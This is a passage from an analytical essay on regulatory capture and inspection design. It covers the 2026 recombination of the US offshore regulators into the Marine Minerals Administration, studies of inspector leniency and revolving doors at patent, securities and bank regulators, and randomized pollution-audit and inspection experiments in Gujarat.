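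Britain changed its rules at about the same time. Operators had to submit a "safety case" for each installation, a document identifying its dangers and showing how the operator would control them. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council recommended a similar approach for the United States, in which the government sets goals and companies must show they can meet them. The advantages they listed, such as making operators and contractors work together on safety, come from the rules, regardless of who employs the inspectors.

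Norway is more informative, because it reformed its safety rules about two decades before it separated its agencies. It moved toward goal-based rules after a blowout in the Ekofisk field in 1977 and the capsizing in 1980 of the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating hotel for oil workers, which killed 123 people. Safety stayed in the same agency as resource management until 2004, when the government gave it to a new Petroleum Safety Authority. This suggests that a country can reform its rules without splitting the regulator, though the split may still have helped.

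The new authority could make unannounced visits with outside experts, and no company could begin drilling without its consent. But the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council describe close dialogue and trust between the authority and the companies, so separation from the leasing agency had not made it hostile to the industry.

The death rates that Graham and Reilly gave Congress do not clearly favor separation. Britain and Norway, which had already separated licensing from safety regulation, had lower rates than the United States, but so did Canada, whose offshore boards did both.

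The effect of separating safety from promotion is especially hard to judge in Japan. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, the nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 the government replaced it with a Nuclear Regulation Authority attached to the environment ministry, and the new regulator issued stricter rules. But no reactor generated electricity from September 2013 to August 2015, so the absence of accidents in those years is almost no evidence of how well the new regulator worked.

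### Comparing many agencies

Studying many agencies can avoid some of the problems of studying one after a disaster. Carrigan (2017) attempted this in a book about regulators that also have other jobs. The financial crisis, Fukushima and the Gulf spill prompted the book, which combines a statistical analysis of federal agencies, a theoretical model and a long study of MMS that extends the argument of his 2014 chapter. His measure of performance draws on scores that the White House budget office gave federal programs in the 2000s for planning, management and results.

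Carrigan takes the costs of competing missions seriously but concludes that combining them is sometimes still better than separating them. The history of offshore drilling suggests that separation can harm work that depends on shared information, as happened at Interior before 1982, when two agencies held different parts of that information.

His conclusion is modest, and the evidence for it has limits. The budget office's scores measured how well officials ran a program, which may have little to do with whether it prevented accidents. An agency could score well by setting and meeting clear targets while missing a danger that none of them covered. Governments also don't assign duties at random. They may give extra missions to agencies whose work is already difficult, and those agencies would perform differently whatever their structure. A reviewer, David Carter, wrote that the book offers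 a hypothesis ready for empirical testing.

### The 2026 merger

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed Order 3451, which merged BOEM and BSEE into the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA). One director now has authority over leasing, safety inspections and environmental enforcement. Revenue collection remains in a separate office.

The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives two main reasons, the first of which is duplication. The bureaus had separate executives, administrative staff and computer systems, although their offices were in the same cities and much of their work overlapped. This argument has some force, and Carrigan's account of the 49 connections between the bureaus supports it. The duplication had apparently grown, because the bureaus still shared a computer system in 2012.

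The second reason, according to the department, is that reviews of the disaster traced its root causes mainly to companies' failures, "not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS". The National Commission did blame the companies most, but it also thought that MMS's mixed duties had made the agency more vulnerable to outside pressure. A safety regulator exists to catch companies' mistakes, so the fact that companies made them doesn't show that the regulator was well designed.

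The department's argument is also hard to reconcile with its decision to keep revenue collection separate. It did so to avoid conflicts of interest, yet it dismissed any conflict between leasing and safety as "perceived". Under MMS, the inspectors had worked beside the leasing staff, not the revenue staff, so the order guards against the conflict that was less likely to affect the inspectors.

Offshore companies mostly supported the plan when Interior announced it in April. Offshore's *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals* reported that the National Ocean Industries Association, a trade group, blamed the two overlapping agencies for "inconsistencies and delays". A company would want quicker permits from a good regulator as well as a bad one, so the industry's support is not evidence of capture. No public document shows that companies asked for the merger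 to weaken safety enforcement.

Democrats in Congress objected two days before Burgum signed the order. Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, report that Senator Martin Heinrich, Representative Jared Huffman and two colleagues asked GAO to investigate whether Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety oversight. According to WorkBoat, they also noted in their letter that Interior had lost staff through a 2025 resignation program and was proposing further cuts while taking on new work, such as leasing the seabed for minerals.

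The environmental group NRDC warned of a return to regulatory capture. In *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, it also accused the administration of gutting the well control rule, one of the main safety reforms after the spill. Interior says all existing rules remain in force. The two positions can be compatible for now, because the department could leave the rules alone in the merger and still rewrite them separately.

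Some of the officials who had examined MMS after the spill also opposed the merger. *'Exceedingly reckless'* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that they thought the Obama administration's changes had been necessary and should stay in place. Bromwich had fought an earlier version of the merger in 2017, telling a House subcommittee that recombining the bureaus would "significantly raise the risk of a catastrophic offshore accident", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government*. These critics know the old agency better than almost anyone, but many helped to design or justify the system that Burgum was dismantling. None of them could cite measurements of how much the separation had improved safety.

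The merger's effect on safety will be hard to isolate. Unlike in the breakup, the rules are officially staying the same, but the number of staff is changing, and so is the amount of drilling they may have to oversee. Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, notes that a recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet. If accidents increase and critics blame the merger, its defenders will be able to point to the extra drilling.

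The details that matter most for safety are still undecided. The order gives the MMA's director nine months to settle the bureau's structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, and a year to report on improvements to inspections. Interior could still preserve part of the separation, for instance by letting a safety chief refuse a permit without needing approval from anyone responsible for leasing. Without waiting for those decisions, the new bureau had completed its first sale of seabed mining areas by November 2026, at 20 cents an acre, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre*.

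### The acting director's next job

The MMA's first acting director, Matt Giacona, lasted eight weeks after the order. On August 27 the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for oilfield services firm Halliburton* reported that he was joining the company that pumped the cement at Macondo, and that his last day would be September 4, according to two industry sources.

Nothing public suggests that Giacona did Halliburton any favors. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog that praised his leadership, guessed that he wanted less stress and more money, the usual explanation for such moves. It also relayed a Politico report that his successor would be Michael Olsen, who had held several posts at Interior. Still, Halliburton will keep working on wells that the MMA regulates, so in theory it has a reason to reward leniency, and other officials can see where their former director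 went.

With separate bureaus, Giacona could still have taken the job, but he would have been in charge of less, because the head of BOEM had no authority over the inspectors who check offshore wells.

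## Statistical studies of inspectors and of officials who move to industry

The inquiries into MMS established that inspectors had friends in the industry, but not whether inspectors with such friends recorded fewer violations than others. Answering that question requires comparing many decisions by many officials, which economists have done for offshore platforms, patents, securities lawsuits and banks. Some studies found that officials were more lenient toward firms they knew or later joined, while others found that officials who later moved to industry were at least as strict as their colleagues.

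### An extra inspector on the platform

*The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013) is the study closest to the Gulf disaster. It uses the offshore regulator's records to examine what changes when the agency sends a larger team to inspect an oil or gas production platform. Inspectors flew out by helicopter, checked the paperwork and watched the crew test safety devices. For a violation, they could issue a warning, order the company to stop using a piece of equipment, or shut down the whole platform. A shutdown could cost a large platform more than $900,000 a day. The study does not cover drilling rigs such as the *Deepwater Horizon*, which had separate inspections.

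Larger teams imposed more sanctions. Inspectors working alone shut down equipment on 19.6% of their visits, teams of two on 25.0% and teams of three on 33.7%. But larger teams also seem to have visited more dangerous platforms. Over the following year, 14.6% of platforms visited by three inspectors reported a spill, fire, injury or similar incident, compared with 7.5% of those visited by one. MMS may have sent larger teams where it expected trouble, so the condition of the platforms could explain some of the extra sanctions.

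Muehlenbachs and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. The inspection office chose each day's platforms before anyone knew where helicopters could fly. When high winds kept helicopters out of part of a district, the inspectors assigned there joined colleagues going to calmer areas. Some platforms therefore got an extra inspector for reasons unrelated to their safety. This happened mainly in the Lake Jackson district of Texas. That district became much larger in October 2003, when MMS closed its Corpus Christi office and transferred that office's platforms to Lake Jackson.

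The study covers 2,008 inspections in that district up to September 2010, about 70% of them by an inspector working alone. Teams were larger on days when wind speeds differed more across the district. Differences in wind speed on the day before or after had no such effect, and neither did differences before the Corpus Christi office closed. The platforms inspected on days when wind speeds differed more were similar in age, depth, output and past violations to those inspected on other days.

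The table gives two estimates of the effect of adding one inspector to an inspection. One adjusts for the characteristics of the platform, its operator and the inspectors, and the other uses only the changes in team size caused by wind. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Number per inspection | Average | Effect of one more inspector (adjusted comparison) | Effect of one more inspector (using the wind) |
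|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 0.46 | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| Equipment shutdowns | 0.48 | **+0.21** | +0.52 |
| Platform shutdowns | 0.03 | **+0.03** | **+0.25** |
| Incidents in the following year | 0.11 | 0.00 | −0.12 |

Taken literally, the wind-based estimate means that adding an inspector leads to one more platform shutdown for every four inspections, although lone inspectors order a shutdown on only about one visit in 50. The true effect is probably much smaller. Uneven wind changed team sizes only slightly, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.48 additional shutdowns per inspection. An extra inspector probably leads to more shutdowns, but how many more is uncertain.

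That uncertainty affects the policy advice. In the published article, Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2016) suggest that larger inspection teams may make enforcement stricter even if agencies conduct fewer inspections. The offshore regulator's scoring system counted a warning as one point, an equipment shutdown as two and a platform shutdown as four. A lone inspector averaged about 1.4 points per visit. Adding a colleague to a visit raised the score by 2.2 points in the wind-based estimate, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.6 in the adjusted comparison. If the lower figure is right, the colleague would have produced more sanctions by inspecting another platform alone.

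An extra inspector could matter because two people notice more than one, but a second person may also make it easier to resist pressure from the company. Inspectors told the Interior Department's investigators that platform workers would say things like "there goes my bonus" to discourage them from writing up violations. In an early draft of *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement*, Muehlenbachs and Cohen argued that the extra inspector must do more than help spot violations, because only severe sanctions rose significantly. This is weak support, because in the later estimates equipment shutdowns rose by more than platform shutdowns, although the estimate for equipment shutdowns was too imprecise to be significant.

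There is even less evidence that the extra sanctions prevented accidents. The adjusted comparison shows no change in incidents, and the wind-based estimate shows a fall larger than the average number of incidents, which is impossible for a typical platform. Accidents are so rare that 2,008 inspections could reveal only a very large effect. Companies also report their own incidents, and stricter inspectors might frighten them into reporting more. Bromwich, who ran the agency after the spill, thought the available penalties were too weak to deter violations.

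Muehlenbachs and colleagues became more optimistic about safety as they revised their paper, though their estimates hardly changed. In December 2013 they estimated the fall in incidents over the following year at 0.11, which was not statistically significant, and wrote that they had no evidence of an effect. In 2015 they called a deterrent effect likely, although their new estimate of 0.12 was not statistically significant either.

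### Inspectors who know the platform

The December 2013 version, *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence*, also tested whether inspectors are more lenient at platforms they have visited before. When the Corpus Christi office closed, many platforms got inspectors who were less familiar with them. In the affected area, the average number of visits an inspector had made to the same platform in the previous five years fell from 1.4 to about 0.5, while the average in the rest of the Gulf barely changed.

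Muehlenbachs and colleagues compared changes in the affected area with changes elsewhere, using 21,689 inspections from 2000 to 2006. Equipment shutdowns in the affected area rose by 0.23 per inspection relative to the rest of the Gulf, a large increase given the overall average of 0.37. Warnings and platform shutdowns did not change significantly. An inspector who knows a platform should be better at finding its faults, so a rise in sanctions when less familiar inspectors take over suggests that the regular inspectors had been lenient.

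However, when the office closed, managers may also have brought the area's inspections into line with the rest of the Gulf, which could have produced the same increase without any change in familiarity. Before the closure, inspectors in the affected area ordered about 0.22 fewer equipment shutdowns per inspection than inspectors elsewhere, after adjusting for differences between the platforms, and the increase almost exactly closed that gap. Reduced familiarity also does not easily explain the timing, because repeat visits dropped soon after 2003, but the increase was statistically significant only in 2009 and 2010 in the draft's year-by-year estimates.

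The draft is also inconsistent about safety. Its introduction and conclusion report no effect of familiarity on incidents, but its results show a statistically significant fall of 0.015 incidents per inspection over the following six months, about half the average, with no change in injuries or deaths.

The 2015 revision no longer includes the familiarity test, and the abstract of the 2016 article mentions only team size. The familiarity finding therefore deserves less weight than the one about larger teams, but it is still the most direct evidence on whether offshore inspectors were more lenient with platforms they knew.

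It is also only partial evidence for rotating inspectors. MMS already rotated them to some extent, since lead inspectors made sure nobody was assigned to the same platform two years in a row. Stricter rotation might reduce favoritism toward a particular crew, but it would do little about the shared careers and old friendships in Lake Charles.

Makkai and Braithwaite (1992) studied the outlook of Australian nursing-home inspectors more directly. According to a summary by Muehlenbachs and colleagues, inspectors whose survey answers showed that they identified with the industry were more likely to give homes good compliance ratings. This comes close to measuring cultural capture, but the link doesn't show which came first, because inspectors who happened to visit well-run homes might have come to think well of the industry.

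### Leniency toward a future employer

Muehlenbachs and colleagues had no records of where inspectors worked before or after MMS, so they could not test whether the hope of an industry job made inspectors lenient. The best test of that comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents and many later join the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them, and then to the firms that hired those examiners.

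The case of the job-seeking inspector in Lake Charles rested on only four inspections, whereas the patent data contain roughly 70,000 applications decided by examiners who later left to represent applicants. The patent office assigns applications almost at random among the examiners in each narrow specialty, so an examiner can't pick out easy cases from a favored firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann could therefore make a fairer comparison of how the same examiner treated different firms.

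Patent examiners approved a larger share of applications from the firms that later hired them. The difference was between 8.5 and 11.9 percentage points, depending on the method, compared with an overall approval rate of 63%. Examiners also narrowed these firms' applications less. Examination normally adds about 65 words of qualification to an application's broadest claim, which reduces what the patent covers. Examiners added 11 to 14 fewer words to applications from firms that later hired them.

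An innocent explanation is possible. An examiner might receive unusually good applications from a firm, approve them on their merits, and then want to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann checked for this in several ways:

- **Neighboring firms.** Departing examiners also favored other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, by about five percentage points in the strictest comparison. These were firms they might have joined but did not.
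- **The job market.** The advantage for a future employer averaged about 7 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 in years of strong growth, when firms were hiring more.
- **Universities.** Examiners who left tended to find jobs near where they had studied, and they had approved more applications from firms close to their old universities. Examiners who stayed at the office had shown no such preference.
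- **Quality.** Patents granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents, so they were probably weaker.

These checks make it hard to believe that good applications explain the whole difference, but they do not show that anyone made a bargain. Tabakovic and Wollmann think an examiner may avoid annoying someone who might soon decide whether to hire her. The firms benefited and the public got weaker patents, but Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the firms set out to influence examiners before calling this capture.

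The same data also give a reason for keeping the revolving door open. Apart from those granted to future or prospective employers, patents granted by departing examiners received about 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. The departing examiners may have been better than average at the job. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that banning examiners from working for patent firms could discourage talented people from joining the office.

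### Lawyers and bank regulators who leave

Research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found nearly the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 lawsuits over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. If they had been trying to please future employers, their cases should have been weaker.

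deHaan and colleagues measured toughness by the money recovered, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. On average, the departing lawyers recovered more money in cases that involved damages, and otherwise did no better or worse than the rest. The toughest were those who later joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Comparing a lawyer who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work with one who joined a firm at the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely.

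This fits the theory that employers pay for demonstrated skill. The results did not change when deHaan and colleagues adjusted for signs of ability, which might explain both winning bigger cases and getting better jobs, and for each lawyer's likelihood of leaving. However, the published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes*, reports some signs of favor-seeking among lawyers based in Washington, and in cases where the defense firm employed more former SEC lawyers.

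The study's main weakness is that it includes only lawsuits the SEC filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a company could do more for it by recommending no lawsuit, and the SEC does not release data on investigations that did not lead to charges. deHaan and colleagues looked at cases that had attracted heavy media attention, which the SEC would have found hard to drop, and found no sign of lighter treatment. This is only indirect evidence about the cases the SEC dropped.

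The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* quotes a similar objection from Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, who said his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. Former staff had many opportunities for such contact. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that more than 400 former employees notified the agency between 2001 and 2010 that they intended to represent someone before it.

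Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, judged the study's limitations too great to allow meaningful conclusions. That seems too harsh about how hard SEC lawyers press a case once it is in court, but it is fair about whether the SEC as a whole is lenient towards the industry.

deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms. They found no systematic difference in results, though they had only 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case. More recent research on a different group of SEC staff is less reassuring. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* describes work by Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee on the staff who review companies' financial statements. They found that revolving-door ties could make reviewers less likely to flag errors, which suggests that newly hired regulators might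 need a cooling-off period. An inspectorate that has to recruit from industry would want to know which result applies to it, and neither study is about safety.

Bank regulators seem to resemble SEC trial lawyers more than patent examiners. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied the careers of more than 35,000 current and former regulators, using résumés posted on a professional networking site. More people moved in both directions between regulators and industry when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, regulators should have moved to industry more often when enforcement was light. Lucca and colleagues suggest that working at a regulator teaches people skills that banks value most when enforcement is strict.

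That evidence is indirect, because it tracks job changes rather than decisions about particular banks. A troubled bank might hire a former regulator for her knowledge of the rules or for her friends at the agency, and the totals would be the same in either case. The résumés are better evidence of how hard it is to keep staff. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The best-educated regulators tended to leave soonest.

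### Who sees the work

The patent and SEC results conflict less than they appear to. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same official treated different firms, whereas deHaan and colleagues compared officials with one another. An official can be better than her colleagues in general and still favor one firm. The citations suggest roughly this pattern among departing patent examiners. An SEC lawyer could also have favored one firm without affecting the averages much.

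Another likely reason is that employers can see some kinds of good work more easily than others. Lawsuits are public, so defense firms across the country can see when a government lawyer wins large damages, and a firm with many clients in trouble would like to hire her. When a patent examiner rejects a weak application, few people notice except the firm that filed it, which wanted the patent. The examiner has little to gain from being strict and may lose a job offer. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, but it fits the economists' prediction that officials will be strict when strictness demonstrates their skill to employers.

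On that reasoning, an offshore inspector is more like a patent examiner. He often works alone, and the only people who see his work are company employees. If he lets a faulty valve pass, there may be no record that he saw it, and the valve may not cause an accident for years. The companies most likely to hire him are the ones he inspects. A nuclear engineer who reviews license applications is in a better position, because she writes technical analyses that other experts can read and judge. An inspectorate could make strictness more rewarding by publishing findings under its inspectors' names, though companies could then put pressure on the inspectors more easily.

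Patent examiners are an imperfect comparison for safety inspectors. They make far more decisions and their mistakes rarely kill anyone, so a safety inspector may feel a stronger duty to be careful. Agencies also differ in where their staff go. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes an analysis of 6,430 directors and executives at the largest American public companies, of whom 495 had worked in government. Of those, 83 came from the military and 65 from the Federal Reserve, but few or none came from the Federal Aviation Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency. Inspectors seldom become directors, so these numbers don't rule out a revolving door at safety agencies. The article reasonably concludes that rules on later employment should differ between agencies.

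### Two examiners for the same bank

Banking also offers the best evidence on the effect of a second examiner. Many American banks answer to both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them on a preset schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the ratings that each supervisor gave the same bank. Because the exams followed a schedule, federal examiners could not have chosen to visit only the worse banks.

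Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The federal ratings seem to have been more accurate, because banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones.

Agarwal and co-authors found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking. Their leniency had more to do with the weight they gave to the local economy and, to some extent, with their resources. A second examiner can therefore correct leniency unrelated to the revolving door, but only part of the correction lasted, because the more lenient supervisor later examined the bank again.

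The federal examiners in that study had trained staff and full access to the bank's books, which an outside litigator usually lacks. The result therefore supports giving a second enforcer the regulator's information more than it supports relying on lawsuits alone. State enforcers were more lenient in the study because they worried about local business, and a state attorney general may be similarly reluctant to act against a company that employs thousands of the state's voters.

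## Field experiments with auditors and inspectors

Researchers who studied platforms and banks had to rely on changes in the wind or a fixed exam schedule to make fair comparisons, but an experimenter can assign inspectors by lottery. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran two such experiments with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the environmental regulator of a heavily industrial state in western India. One changed who chose and paid the private auditors who measured factories' pollution. The other sent the board's own inspectors to factories that those inspectors had not chosen.

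### Auditors hired by the factory

The private audits began in 1996, when the High Court of Gujarat decided that government inspections were failing to control pollution and required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside firm to audit them every year. The auditors visited in three different seasons, measured what the plant released into the air and water, and reported to the board. The court barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to strike off firms that filed false reports.

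By 2009 the board, the plants and the auditors all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years at 473 plants, most of them textile factories. A lottery moved 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

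1. **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. **Payment.** The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, averaging 45,000 rupees, instead of a payment from the plant.
3. **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Bonuses.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

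The colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

This pattern is more likely to have come from auditors making numbers up than from capture of the board, which Duflo and colleagues considered as an explanation. If officials had set the limit at a level that plants could just meet, many honest readings would fall slightly below it, but the colleges' readings did not cluster there.

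Auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as within the legal limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one, a fall of roughly 80%. Better auditors cannot explain the difference, because firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one.

The auditors therefore already knew how to measure pollution correctly but lacked a reason to report it. This is encouraging for an inspectorate that has to recruit from industry, since it suggests the same people can behave differently under different terms. But the lottery also separated auditors from their regular clients, so we can't learn from it how an auditor would have treated an old friend, which was the worry about the inspectors in Lake Charles.

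### Did the plants clean up?

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter. The plants averaged 191 milligrams per liter, and the legal limit was 30.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly.

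The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up and many were still over the limit. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. When the board found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the electricity cut off over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit. The new system thus gave better information to a regulator that was already willing to punish serious offenders, whereas a captured regulator might have ignored the same reports.

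The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it does not show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but they began at the same time for every plant under the new system. The changes probably also depended on one another. With a fixed fee but no lottery, a plant could still choose a lenient auditor, and without re-checks an auditor could still take a bribe.

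The central fund used money raised for the study, not fees from industry, so the result is not an argument against the NRC's practice of charging the plants it regulates. A compulsory fee might work just as well as outside money if no plant could choose its inspector or refuse to pay.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and omit some of the plants' costs.

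### Inspections chosen by lottery

The inspection experiment ran at the same time and included some of the same plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' research network, describes a sample of 960 plants in three districts. A lottery assigned 481 of them to extra inspections and left 479 with the usual number. Each plant in the first group got a visit in the first quarter of the year and had about a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter.

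The board's own engineers and scientists made the extra visits, so the inspections were no less expert than usual, but officials could not choose which plants in the group to visit. A rule like this should appeal to people worried about capture, because it stops officials from skipping their friends' plants.

The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that plants complied only slightly more often. According to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the economists' own account for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, the visits mainly moved plants from just above the limit to just below it. Most plants already had equipment that would have cut their pollution sharply, but the extra visits led few of them to use it.

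The reason is that the board reserved its penalties for the worst polluters, and the extra inspections uncovered few new cases that it would have punished. They found many more plants at one or two times the legal limit, but no additional plants at five or ten times the limit. The economists concluded that an average plant would have escaped penalties even if inspectors had come every day.

The officials already had a good idea which plants polluted most. Duflo and colleagues estimated that, when officials chose which plants to inspect, half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The economists then built a model of how the board picks plants and how plants respond. In its simulations, inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random.

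That figure is the best available measure of what inspectors' judgment is worth, but it depends on the board punishing only extreme violations. If the board had also fined moderate offenders, a random visit would have been worth more. The model also assumes that officials choose plants to reduce pollution as much as they can. A captured official would choose differently, so the figure measures the value of judgment in an agency that is trying to do its job.

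The assumption seems reasonable for Gujarat. When officials chose which plants to visit, they picked extreme violators more often than the lottery did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had been protecting the worst plants. They could also have visited dirty plants often to collect bribes, but the board's record of closure notices and disconnections makes that less likely to be the main explanation.

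Officials already suspected the dirtiest plants but had little data on what they emitted. According to Microeconomic Insights, inspectors judged a whole year's pollution from a couple of visits lasting about half an hour. Honest audits gave officials regular measurements, which may be why the audits changed the dirtiest plants' behavior when random inspections did not.

### Independence without losing judgment

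The experiments' results are compatible because they come from changing different decisions. The audits improved when factories had no say in who audited them, whereas the inspections achieved little when inspectors could not choose where to look. An inspectorate can therefore deny companies any influence over who inspects them and still let inspectors follow their suspicions.

Some random inspections are still useful as a check on the inspectors. Suppose, following the simulation, that a visit chosen by an official reduces pollution by three units and a random visit reduces it by one. An agency that made 100 visits and chose 10 of them at random would reduce pollution by 280 units instead of 300, a loss of about 7%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because officials would give up their least promising visits first. In return, managers would learn whether plants that a particular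 inspector never chose to visit had serious violations.

These results also suggest that an outside litigator, such as an attorney general, who lacked inside knowledge would choose companies to investigate about as well as the lottery did. She might spend most of her effort on average firms unless she could see the inspectors' files.

The Gujarat audits also show that adding a second checker can fail. The court created one because it did not trust the first, but it let the factories choose and pay their auditors, who mostly provided false reassurance for more than a decade.

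### Later evidence from India and Italy

Gujarat adopted the new audit system. 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the study, reports that the board's revised scheme of January 2015 cited the findings and provided for random assignment, preset fees and re-checks by academic experts. 3ie gives no figures on how accurate the audits have been since. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the re-checks began colluding with the auditors.

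India's national government introduced its own audit rules in August 2025, partly because state pollution boards were short of staff. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the boards' 11,562 posts were vacant. The rules bar auditors from having financial or other relationships with the companies they audit, but leave the method of payment to later guidelines. They also let companies hire auditors to check the companies' own compliance.

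Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students, notes that the rules call for random selection of auditors. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, provided a senior civil servant approves written reasons. This protects the public from bad auditors, but it also lets a captured official overrule a sound audit. The rules do not require anyone to publish the audits, so an outside litigator might never learn of the disagreement.

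The strongest later evidence comes from Italian local government. Mayors chose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets until a 2011 reform introduced random assignment. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* reports that each town switched when its current auditor's term expired. Because these terms ended at different times, researchers could compare towns that had switched with those still waiting.

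Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns under the new system ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, and that the improvement lasted. It was greatest where the risk of capture had been highest before the reform, which supports the idea that the auditors' independence caused it. It was also greater where the auditors had more expertise. The study was not a randomized trial of the reform, and managing town budgets is very different from keeping machinery safe. But it suggests that who appoints the auditor also matters outside Gujarat, and that independent auditors still need to know their subject.

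### Why safety is harder to audit

Re-checking worked in Gujarat because a second team could visit the same chimney or drainpipe within days and measure the same thing with the same instruments. Some safety checks can be repeated in the same way, such as testing a valve or measuring the wall of a corroded pipe like the one at Byron. But MMS could not have used an instrument to determine whether BP's deep cement plug was safe. Two engineers might have disagreed about it, and if the well had held, nobody would have learned which of them was right.

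Bonuses for accuracy could even do harm where the only measure of accuracy is another expert's opinion. An auditor who earned more for agreeing with a second reviewer would have a reason to leave out an unusual warning. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's staff were nearly right about the cracked nozzles but missed the hole in the lid, and a reviewer with the same training might well have confirmed their findings. A second team can rerun a test on an AI model, but both teams will miss a danger that the test doesn't cover.

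Serious accidents are rare, which made the breakup of MMS hard to judge and would be a problem even for a randomized trial. Suppose one offshore platform in 1,000 has a serious accident each year, and honest audits would cut that risk in half. An experiment as large as the one in Gujarat, with about 240 platforms in each group for two years, would have roughly an even chance of seeing no serious accidents in either group.

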